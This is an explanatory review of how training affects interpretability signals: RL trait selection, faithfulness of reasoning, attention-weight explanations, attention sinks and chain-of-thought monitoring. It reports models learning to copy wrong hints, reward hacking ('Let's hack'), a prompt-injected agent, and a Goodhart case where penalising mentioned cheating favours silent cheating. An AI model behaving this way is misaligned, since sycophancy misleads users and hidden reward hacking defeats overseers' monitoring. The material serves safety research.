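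The decline speeds up from 4 percentage points in the first update to nearly 6 around the sixth, then slows, because the variance is greatest when half the outputs show reasoning. If 99% of outputs had shown reasoning at the start, the same pressure would have lowered the share to 98.7% after one update, 90.5% after ten and 48% after twenty. A developer who checked early would have seen almost no change. If every output had shown reasoning, selection could not have changed the share, because there would have been no terse outputs to favour.

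So far the trait has been a property of the text, so transmission has been zero. We now score each output by how much its answer depends on the written reasoning. Before the update, outputs that show reasoning score 0.9 and terse ones score 0, for an average of 0.72. The update changes the shares as before and also makes the model slightly better at reaching the answer without its reasoning, so the same texts that scored 0.9 now score 0.85. The average falls to 0.76 × 0.85 = 0.646. Selection accounts for −0.036 of the change and transmission for −0.038. Counting only the outputs that show reasoning would therefore miss about half of the decline.

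### A trait that rises or falls while the reward stays the same

Soubki and colleagues began with a policy simple enough that they could calculate everything exactly, a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every action had a hidden quality, which set its chance of earning a reward, and a yes-or-no trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers made the trait more common among high-quality actions, more common among low-quality ones, or unrelated to quality. They then ran 2,000 GRPO updates.

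The trait rose when it was associated with quality and fell when it was associated with poor quality. The reward followed the same course in every case because the traits had no effect on it, so a developer watching only the reward could not have told these runs apart. The Price equation necessarily reproduced the trait's path. Real language models have too many possible outputs to list, so researchers have to estimate the covariance from samples. In the table, estimates using 64 or more samples per update predicted the final trait level to within about 0.005. With fewer samples, the error was as large as 0.024.

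### Learning to copy a hint

Next, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and, except in the control runs, a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. Each condition had three runs, and each run had 100 updates and 12,800 answers.

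The sycophancy test used 512 questions, each asked once with one wrong hint and once with a different one. The score was how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint recommended it than when the hint recommended the other wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| Training hints | What happened to sycophancy by the end |
|---|---|
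| None, or correct 10% or 25% of the time | Stayed near zero |
| Correct 50% of the time | One run in three followed almost every wrong hint |
| Correct 75% or 90% of the time | Two runs in three followed almost every wrong hint |

This pattern makes sense in terms of the covariance between copying and reward. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so copying it doesn't raise the expected reward. For a model that can't yet do the arithmetic, copying a hint that is right 75% of the time triples the expected reward. The reward was correctly specified throughout, but copying was another way to get it. The arithmetic was not too hard for the model, since the control group learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly when they came without hints.

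The differences between runs matter as much as the averages, because knowing the reward and the training data was not enough to predict which trait the model would acquire. When hints were right 90% of the time, only two runs in three ended up copying almost every wrong hint. One possible reason is that copying increases reward less in runs that happen to learn the arithmetic early.

The Price estimate, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. The experiment bears only indirectly on explanations, because the score used only the model's final letter. The model was instructed to work step by step, but the score doesn't show whether that working mentioned the hint.

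### Fifteen internal features

In the third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked sparse features while training Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and rewarding only correct answers. Before training, they chose 15 of the 32,768 features in an existing sparse autoencoder fitted to the activations at layer 12. Five had the strongest positive correlation with reward (about 0.25 to 0.27), five had the strongest negative correlation (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five controls had a correlation close to zero. They scored each output on a feature by taking the feature's highest activation anywhere in the output.

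They trained only the layers after layer 12, so the same text produced the same features at every step and transmission was zero. Over 20 updates, features with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative correlation became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, though the model kept improving, with its accuracy on training problems rising from 16% to 63% over the whole run. Some of the controls moved temporarily, but they ended near where they began.

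For the ten features correlated with reward, the Price estimates of the changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02. Perfect agreement would give 1 for both. These figures exclude the five controls. Because the equation is true by definition, this agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem, but it does show that 512 samples per update were enough to estimate the covariance well. The more informative finding is that a feature's correlation with reward before training was a fair guide to the direction in which training would move it.

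That guide was less reliable when Soubki and colleagues repeated the experiment with every layer trainable, as in ordinary training. Transmission was still tiny for features with a negative correlation, averaging 2.1% of the size of the observed change, but it averaged 55.2% for features with a positive correlation. For example, feature 27505 had an initial correlation with reward of 0.26, and selection raised its average activation by about 0.10 over the first three updates. But the updated model also represented the same texts differently, which lowered the average by about 0.15, so it fell overall. This happened in all three runs.

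Estimates for those first three updates were unreliable because the model had changed so much that a few of the 512 samples received almost all the weight. Soubki and colleagues therefore took fresh samples from both versions of the model and measured the two terms directly. These measurements confirmed that the terms had opposite signs for feature 27505. They also showed that in one run selection lowered one of the controls by 0.14, more than the 0.10 by which it raised feature 27505, even though that control's correlation with reward had been almost exactly zero. A near-zero correlation before training therefore does not guarantee that a trait will stay the same.

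### Which pressure caused the change?

The Price equation separates a change in which outputs a model produces from a change in how it processes them, but it does not explain why some outputs became more probable. In the worked example, terse outputs may have become more common because they were more often correct, because a penalty reduced the reward for long ones, or because training on unrelated prompts had a side effect. The selection term is −0.04 in each case, but a developer who wanted to stop the decline would need a different remedy for each cause.

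Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, addresses this question in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and published on December 3, 2026. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It differs from Soubki and colleagues' work mainly because they aim to account for how much of a change came from selection and how much from transmission, while Apollo Research wants to trace changes to their causes in training, so that developers can address what produces misaligned traits. Apollo Research tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and argues that such measurements would give researchers a common basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

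Evidence from another kind of training suggests that the most obvious pressure may not be what changes a property. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied methods that select training examples by a score. Its theory predicted that selection would change a model's misalignment only to the extent that misaligned outputs were more or less likely to score well. In most of the cases tested, misalignment varied by less than 10 percentage points across scores, yet the models' behaviour still changed. Even with no selection, training reduced one form of misalignment by 22%. The evidence suggested that these changes came from a shift in the training data caused by the labelling process. In one case where misalignment did vary with the score, the theory's predictions held.

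### Accounting is not forecasting

Calculating ω for an update requires the model from after the update, so the Price equation can explain a past change but can't predict the next one. The covariance at one step may also be a poor guide to later steps, because training changes the model. For example, copying a hint increases reward until the model learns arithmetic, after which copying makes no difference or reduces reward. Soubki and colleagues say that forecasting a whole training run would require further assumptions about how the covariance changes.

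*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to predict when reinforcement learning should favour reasoning about how to get reward over behaviour that gets high reward without such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line when the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the diversity of tasks are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The prediction could turn out to be wrong for language models.

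Results from models are mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking. At different points in a run of RLVR, they teach a model what its grader likes and what some other authority likes, then track whose preferences the model follows. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate their result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and reports that the effect did not appear. This was a small project on one model, but it suggests that training does not always strengthen a trait that reward could plausibly strengthen as a side effect.

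Internal traits are also hard to track across updates, because the model may come to represent the same concept in a slightly different direction in its activations while the autoencoder still measures the old one. Feature 27505 became less active on the same texts, but we can't tell from that alone whether the concept became less important to the model or its direction changed. Soubki and colleagues kept the direction fixed, and note that in practice researchers may have to recheck or refit their measurements as training goes on. Whether sparse features keep their meaning during further training has to be tested separately. Freezing the early layers avoids the problem, but developers are unlikely to accept that restriction in a real training run.

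### When faithful reasoning should last

For faithfulness, the selection term has three possible signs, which roughly match the sorting of rewards into aligned, in conflict and orthogonal.

Training favours outputs with faithful reasoning if they tend to get higher rewards. This is likely on problems the model can't reliably solve without writing out the steps. Suppose a model gets 90% of such problems right when it relies on its written steps and 50% when it doesn't. Rewarding only correct answers is then enough to make the model rely on its written steps more often.

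If faithful reasoning tends to get less reward, selection erodes it. Length penalties are an obvious possible cause, and GRPO can greatly amplify a small one. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, six with full working and two terse, and the penalty for full working is 0.05. If only the answers with full working are correct, they get 0.95 and the terse ones get 0, so the penalty hardly matters. If all eight are correct, the rewards are 0.95 and 1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is now tiny, so the six get an *A* of about −0.6 and the two get about +1.7. A penalty of 0.001 would have given the same values. As the model improves, it will get all eight answers right on more questions, so the sign of the covariance can change during a run even if the reward function stays the same.

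If faithful reasoning makes no difference to the reward, selection for reward does nothing to preserve it, or to restore it if it declines. It may still persist. In the tabular experiment, a trait unrelated to quality did not consistently rise or fall. But chance differences between batches and side effects of other learning can change such a trait, as with the control feature that fell without being correlated with reward.

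Transmission complicates all three cases, because faithfulness depends on the model as well as the text. Once training has led a model to memorize 5!, the same written calculation may no longer be a faithful account of how it reaches 120. Faithfulness could therefore fall even if selection favoured worked solutions throughout. But whether the text mentions a hint is fixed once the model has written it, so selection accounts for all of the change in how often mentions occur. A researcher who tracks mentions over training may miss part of the change in faithfulness.

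*T* can also be misleading because it is an average over whatever prompts the researcher chose. If a model's reasoning becomes more faithful on ordinary mathematics but less faithful on the few tasks where it cheats, *T* could stay level or rise. To assess safety, researchers need to measure the covariance on the tasks where concealment would matter.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This applies to explanations when training directly rewards or penalises what they say. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for cheating on a task and an average of 0.6 for honest work, and the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the model's reasoning mentions cheating. Open cheating now earns 0.5, honest work 0.6 and silent cheating 1. Training therefore favours silent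 cheating most, and reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is no longer good evidence of honesty.

Trait hitchhiking doesn't require anyone to target the explanation. In the arithmetic experiment, the reward measured exactly what the researchers wanted, and some models still learned to copy wrong hints. Goodhart's law does, however, make one of Soubki and colleagues' suggestions risky for explanations. If training amplifies an undesirable trait, they propose subtracting a penalty for it from the task reward:

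$$r_{\text{new}}(x,a) = r_{\text{task}}(x,a) - \lambda\, s_{\text{undesired}}(x,a)$$

A penalty could work well for copied hints, since a researcher can score the copying directly. But any available score for unfaithful reasoning is only a proxy, and the penalty would make that proxy a training target. Their other recommendation is to measure unwanted traits throughout training as well as at the end, which avoids this problem only as long as the developer keeps those measurements out of the reward.

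## Do attention weights explain predictions, and does the answer depend on training?

By 2019, language model researchers often published sentences with the words shaded by attention weight and said that the darkest words had led the model to its answer. Two studies that year tested this claim and found it mostly wrong. In a third, researchers objected to those tests.

The three studies worked mainly with text classifiers built on recurrent networks, which are older and simpler than Transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and produces a vector for each word, its hidden state. The usual version reads in both directions, so the hidden state at one word can contain information from any other. An attention layer gives each hidden state *h*<sub>t</sub> a weight α<sub>t</sub>, and the classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average:

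$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Most of these models have a single set of weights per text, whereas a Transformer has one for every head and token.

### The 2019 debate

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on movie reviews, tweets, news, hospital records and several other kinds of text.

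Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is how much the prediction changes when they delete the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no relationship. Attention and gradients had an average τ of about 0.37 on IMDB movie reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

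They then changed only the attention weights in trained models. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Weights that highlighted "was" gave the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible. Hospital records were a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words in such records are decisive.

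In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked a narrower question, whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, leaving aside how those states relate to the original words. To erase a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. In models with attention over sentences, they erased either the sentence with the highest weight or a random one. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class.

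That result could simply reflect repetition, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking should take fewer erasures. Ranking by attention usually did better than a random order but worse than ranking by gradient. In every model that combined information across words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models with attention over individual words, the class often changed only after they had erased a large share of the text.

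Like Jain and Wallace, they got much better results from simpler networks. The class changed after fewer erasures when each hidden state could contain information only from nearby words. When each state contained information only from its own word, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. Both pairs of researchers suspected that recurrent networks spread the evidence from one word across many hidden states. If the state at "was" contains information about "waste", a high weight on "was" could accurately reflect the importance of that state but mislead anyone who takes it as the importance of the word.

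Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the alternative weights. A trained component computes the attention weights, and the rest of the network is trained with it. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and chosen new weights for each text, so no model had produced them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the classifier reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

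They proposed four tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights for every word. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so attention was hardly needed there and changing the weights could prove little. Another trains eight models that differ only in their random starting values. On records without diabetes, attention already varied widely between these models, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less extreme.

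A third test passes the weights to a much simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The last test trains a second recurrent model, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

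Here *b* is the original model and *a* the adversary. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly the training favours different weights. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to produce one model that works on every text. The F1 scores were:

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie reviews | IMDB |
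|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, the recurrent model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

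The simple network did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. Ordinary attention is therefore far from arbitrary. But this test shows which words are useful for the task, and the recurrent model may have relied on different words. The results are evidence that attention weights contain information about the text, which is a weaker claim than that they are faithful to the model.

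The adversary was also more successful than the paper's title suggests. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap. On IMDB, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original model's. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. So for some tasks, two networks with the same architecture can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, depending on what training rewarded. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) also altered attention through training, and showed that this can stop attention from reflecting what a model relies on, with little loss of accuracy.

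Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and advised caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why researchers who wanted faithful importance scores for words used attention at all, when other methods existed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

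### Training that makes attention more faithful

Hidden states that are too similar can make attention weights meaningless. Suppose a text has two hidden states, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weighted average of (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), which is almost the same vector. If the states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the average from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

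Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \cos\left(h_t,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j\right)$$

The measure is 1 when all the hidden states point in the same direction. In ordinary recurrent networks it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the 14 tasks tested, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. Training for accuracy does nothing to prevent hidden states from becoming this similar, because a network whose hidden states each summarise the whole text can classify it well whatever the attention weights are.

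Their remedy was to keep the same kind of network and add a term to the training loss, where *y* is the correct answer, *x* the input and λ the strength of the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, \text{conicity}(H)$$

On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Any loss of accuracy was small on most tasks, and a few tasks improved, but accuracy on questions about CNN news articles fell from 63.1% to 58.2%.

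Attention became more faithful by several measures. Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially, and the model's decision usually changed after fewer erasures from the top of the attention ranking. Correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews and from 0.16 to 0.70 on a question-answering task that requires two supporting facts. Punctuation makes up 11% of tokens on Yelp, and its share of the attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Human judges also preferred the new weights as explanations, although that tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

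Making hidden states less similar almost guarantees that shuffling the attention weights will change the output, so the shuffling result adds little evidence beyond the fall in conicity. The correlation with gradients is more informative because the training did not target it. However, it did not improve on every task, and it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Gradients are also an imperfect standard, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged.

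The added penalty depends on the hidden states and not on the attention weights, so it puts no direct pressure on the explanation. It made the weights more meaningful by changing the hidden states they average. Mohankumar and colleagues got similar benefits by changing the architecture so that the network removes from each new hidden state the part that points along the mean of the earlier ones. This network also had low conicity, earlier changes of decision and greater sensitivity to shuffling, with no extra term in the loss. Training with this penalty can therefore make attention more faithful in a given type of network, but a developer who controls the architecture may not need the penalty.

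### Attention that learns a code

Attention weights can also stop being faithful because the rest of the network learns to use them as a signal. For example, a classifier could put all its attention weight on the first word of every positive review and on the last word of every negative one. The later layers could then classify a review based only on which of the two words received the weight. The classifier could be very accurate, but its attention weights would not show which words made a review positive.

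In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) call this a combinatorial shortcut and describe an experiment to detect it. They trained classifiers on IMDB reviews and restricted attention to the first five tokens of each review and four extra tokens, the letters A, B, C and D. These letters were the same for every review, so they contained no information about it. The attention layer could use the whole review to compute the weights, but the later layers received only the weighted tokens.

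In the simplest version, the model put 68% of its attention on "A" for positive reviews and 93% on the other three letters for negative ones. The attention layer was in effect classifying the review and passing on the result through which letters it attended to. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model used the same code in repeated runs because, in its word vectors, "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other letters are slightly closer to "bad". With a more complex network after the attention layer, the letters received 17% of the attention for positive reviews and 85% for negative ones.

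Training rewarded only correct classification, so the code in the attention weights is a case of incidental optimization. It arises because the attention layer and the later layers learn together. During training, the later layers receive only the combinations of text and weights that the attention layer produces, and in those combinations the weights alone can predict the label.

Bai and colleagues tried two ways of breaking that link. In one, they trained the later layers with random attention weights, froze them, and only then trained the attention layer. A choice of letter had no meaning to the frozen layers, so a code could not develop as easily. In the other, they trained everything together but gave each example an importance of

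$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

where *y* is the label and *m* the set of attention weights. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those with most of their attention on "A" are. A positive review with that pattern counts for 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a negative one counts for 0.5/0.1, or 5. After this correction the pattern no longer predicts the label.

In the simplest version, random weights reduced the attention on the letters to 7% for positive reviews and 21% for negative ones, and the importance correction reduced both to about 7%. The correction was less successful with the more complex network, where it cut the negative figure from 85% to 21% but the positive one rose from 17% to 21%.

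They also used attention to explain a separate classifier, by training an attention layer to pick the ten words of a review that best accounted for the classifier's decision. The attention layer could see the decision, so it could easily learn to encode it in its choice of words. When the classifier received only those ten words, it repeated its original decision 48.8% of the time, no better than a coin flip. Random-weight training raised this to 97.1%, but the same change may make attention less reliable on other kinds of data. On images of handwritten digits, random-weight training lowered the figure from 94.9% to 66.3%, while the importance correction raised it to 99.8%.

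### Attention sinks

Large language models have a related problem that arises without anyone deliberately creating it. Much of their attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a widely discussed explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself.

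In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the head's attention weight on average. In the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink. With random tokens as input, 91% still did, so the sink has little to do with what the first word means.

They also found that the first token's value vector was much shorter than those of other tokens. A large weight on a short value vector adds little to a head's output. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05, and another token has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.04, and the other contributes a vector of length 0.1. Someone reading only the weights would think the first token eight times as important, when it contributes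 less than half as much.

The sink may still be useful to the model. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that it protects against over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors too alike. A head can avoid adding unwanted information by putting its weight on the sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink contains structured information about the whole input, so the first token may not be uninformative.

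Sinks are partly a product of training. When Gu and colleagues trained small models from scratch, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and they disappeared when there was too little training data. Raising weight decay, a common setting that pulls parameters towards zero, from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* found that if every training text began with a special start token, removing that token after training also removed the sink. If training never used a start token, a slightly weaker sink formed on whatever token came first.

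Well-trained softmax models formed sinks under all of these choices, but changing the architecture prevented them. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that lets each weight vary independently, no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studied a task in which the model should act only when it sees a trigger, and proved that a one-layer softmax model must form sinks at nearly all positions before the trigger as its performance approaches perfection. In an experiment with four-layer models, attention based on the ReLU function, whose weights need not sum to one, put almost no weight on the first token.

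### Gated attention

It is also possible to keep softmax and give heads another way to contribute nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after the attention calculation:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W)$$

Here *Y* is a head's output, *X* is the current token's vector and *W* contains learned parameters. The sigmoid function σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

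Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates and measured the average share of attention on the first token:

| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate values for each head and each element of its output | 4.8% |
| One value for each head | 7.3% |
| Same values for all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% |
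| Same values whatever the input | 36.4% |
| Values limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

The attention sink almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token and could close almost completely. The best version was also slightly better at predicting text and answering test questions, so sinks could be removed without hurting performance.

This is strong evidence that architecture matters, because a small architectural change removed most of a distortion that ordinary training had produced in one model after another for years. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, which Qiu and colleagues did not test. Anyone who uses the attention weights of a gated model as an explanation also has to take the gates into account. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a word and its gate is at 0.05, the word's value vector enters the output at 0.045 of its full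 size. If another head puts 0.2 of its weight on a word and its gate is at 0.8, that word's value vector enters at 0.16 of its full size.

### Attention as attribution in large models

Researchers still use attention to find out which parts of a prompt influenced an output, mainly because it takes little extra compute. The model already computes the weights, while removing parts of the prompt one at a time requires running the model again for each removal.

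The simplest way to explain a prediction with attention weights is to average them over all heads and layers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) notes that earlier work found such methods accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. Heads do different jobs, and an average mixes the useful ones with the rest. When the small model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's field goals, one head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances in its answer, while two other heads put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the text.

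Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score for a part *s* of the prompt is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where Attn is the weight that head *h* in layer ℓ puts on *s*, averaged over the tokens of the output, and θ is the learned coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random parts of many prompts, record how much less likely the original output becomes, and choose the θ that best predicts these effects. After that, explaining a new output requires no further removals. AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every example and was several times faster. It worked both for documents in the prompt and for the written reasoning before an answer.

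So the attention weights of these models contain enough information to predict the effect of removing parts of the prompt, although a simple average may not reveal it. But the coefficients are specific to one model, and may need to be fitted again if further training changes what the attention heads do.

*AgentWatcher* (2026) uses a cruder method to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent reads. It averages an attribution model's attention weights over heads and layers to find the text that may have caused the agent's action. These averages are noisy, and some words of a malicious instruction may have low weights. AgentWatcher therefore looks for local sinks such as full stops, which can gather information from the segment before them, and keeps the surrounding text. A full stop's high weight can help locate the relevant text, even though it doesn't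 mean that the full stop itself mattered. But if the agent runs on a different model from the attribution model, the weights may not show how the agent reached its decision.

Average attention weights can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word, which models sometimes disobey. In cases where the model was especially likely to use the word, the average weight on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal, not a direct indicator of what information the model uses. Because the paper averaged over heads, a few individual heads may still have differed.

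### Before and after RLHF

No published study appears to have measured the faithfulness of attention in the same language model before and after RLHF. The experiments that show the strongest effects of training used small classifiers and changed the training objective from the start instead of further training a finished model.

The nearest comparison comes from Gu and colleagues, who measured the share of heads with a sink in four base models and in their chat versions, which had received further training on following instructions:

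| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 98.9% |

Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and their attention-sink figures hardly changed. But a head can keep its sink while the rest of its weight moves to different words, and nobody checked whether the weights became better or worse at predicting the effects of removing those words.

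The models needed for a proper test exist. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared the written self-explanations of Olmo 3 after successive stages of training, and found signs that the later stages may make them more faithful. The stages included supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (which learns from preferred and rejected answers) and RLVR. A researcher could fit AT2's coefficients before one of these stages, then test both the old coefficients and refitted ones on the same prompts afterwards. If the old coefficients failed and the new ones worked, the heads' roles would have changed while attention stayed informative. If the new coefficients failed too, the training would have weakened the link between attention and what the model relies on.

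## Why is a chain of thought informative before anyone trains it to be?

A chain of thought is written in language people can already read, whereas attention weights need some decoding. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer rather than the reasoning, yet the reasoning often reveals what the model is about to do. Korbak and colleagues describe models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward, or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after a prompt injection misled them.

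A July 2025 position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations gives two reasons why a chain of thought is informative before anyone trains it to be. Models can't do some tasks without writing down their reasoning. On other tasks they don't need to write it down but tend to anyway, probably because they learned from people who explain themselves.

### Imitating human reasoning

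Korbak and colleagues argue that pretraining on human text gives a model a strong "natural language prior", so it uses words in its reasoning much as people do. Suppose a train leaves at 2:40 and travels for 95 minutes. A solution on a homework site would probably add an hour to get 3:40, then 35 minutes to get 4:15. A model that predicts such text well will write the same steps, and "3:40" will have its usual meaning.

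In human writing, conclusions also tend to agree with the reasoning that precedes them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a purely pretrained model may therefore depend more on its own written steps than one trained with RLHF.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested a 175-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning left its accuracy about the same on almost every task, and replacing the reasoning with dots made it no more accurate than answering directly. The benefit seems to have come from the meaning of the sentences rather than from information hidden in their wording or from extra computing time.

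Imitating human writing makes a model's reasoning readable but not necessarily complete. A student who has seen the answer key will usually write out a normal solution and not mention the key. A model that has learned from such solutions may do the same without any intention to deceive.

### When the model has to write

A Transformer produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If an early layer needs a result from a late one, the model has to write a token and start another pass. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough series of steps, each depending on earlier ones, must go through the text, which acts as the model's working memory.

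For example, suppose five cups stand in a row, ordered ABCDE, and a list of moves rearranges them. Swapping the first two cups gives BACDE. Moving the last cup to the front gives EBACD, and swapping the second and fifth cups gives EDACB. If the model writes the new order after every move, each step needs only the latest order and the next move, however long the list is. If it has to answer immediately, it must combine all the moves within a fixed number of layers.

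Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can't do this for lists of every length. With *T* written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can, provided its vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. They also trained small models on problems of this kind. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out steps, but without those steps they needed very many layers or failed altogether. One layer was enough without any written steps for finding out whether a list contains an odd number of ones, a problem where the order of the list doesn't matter.

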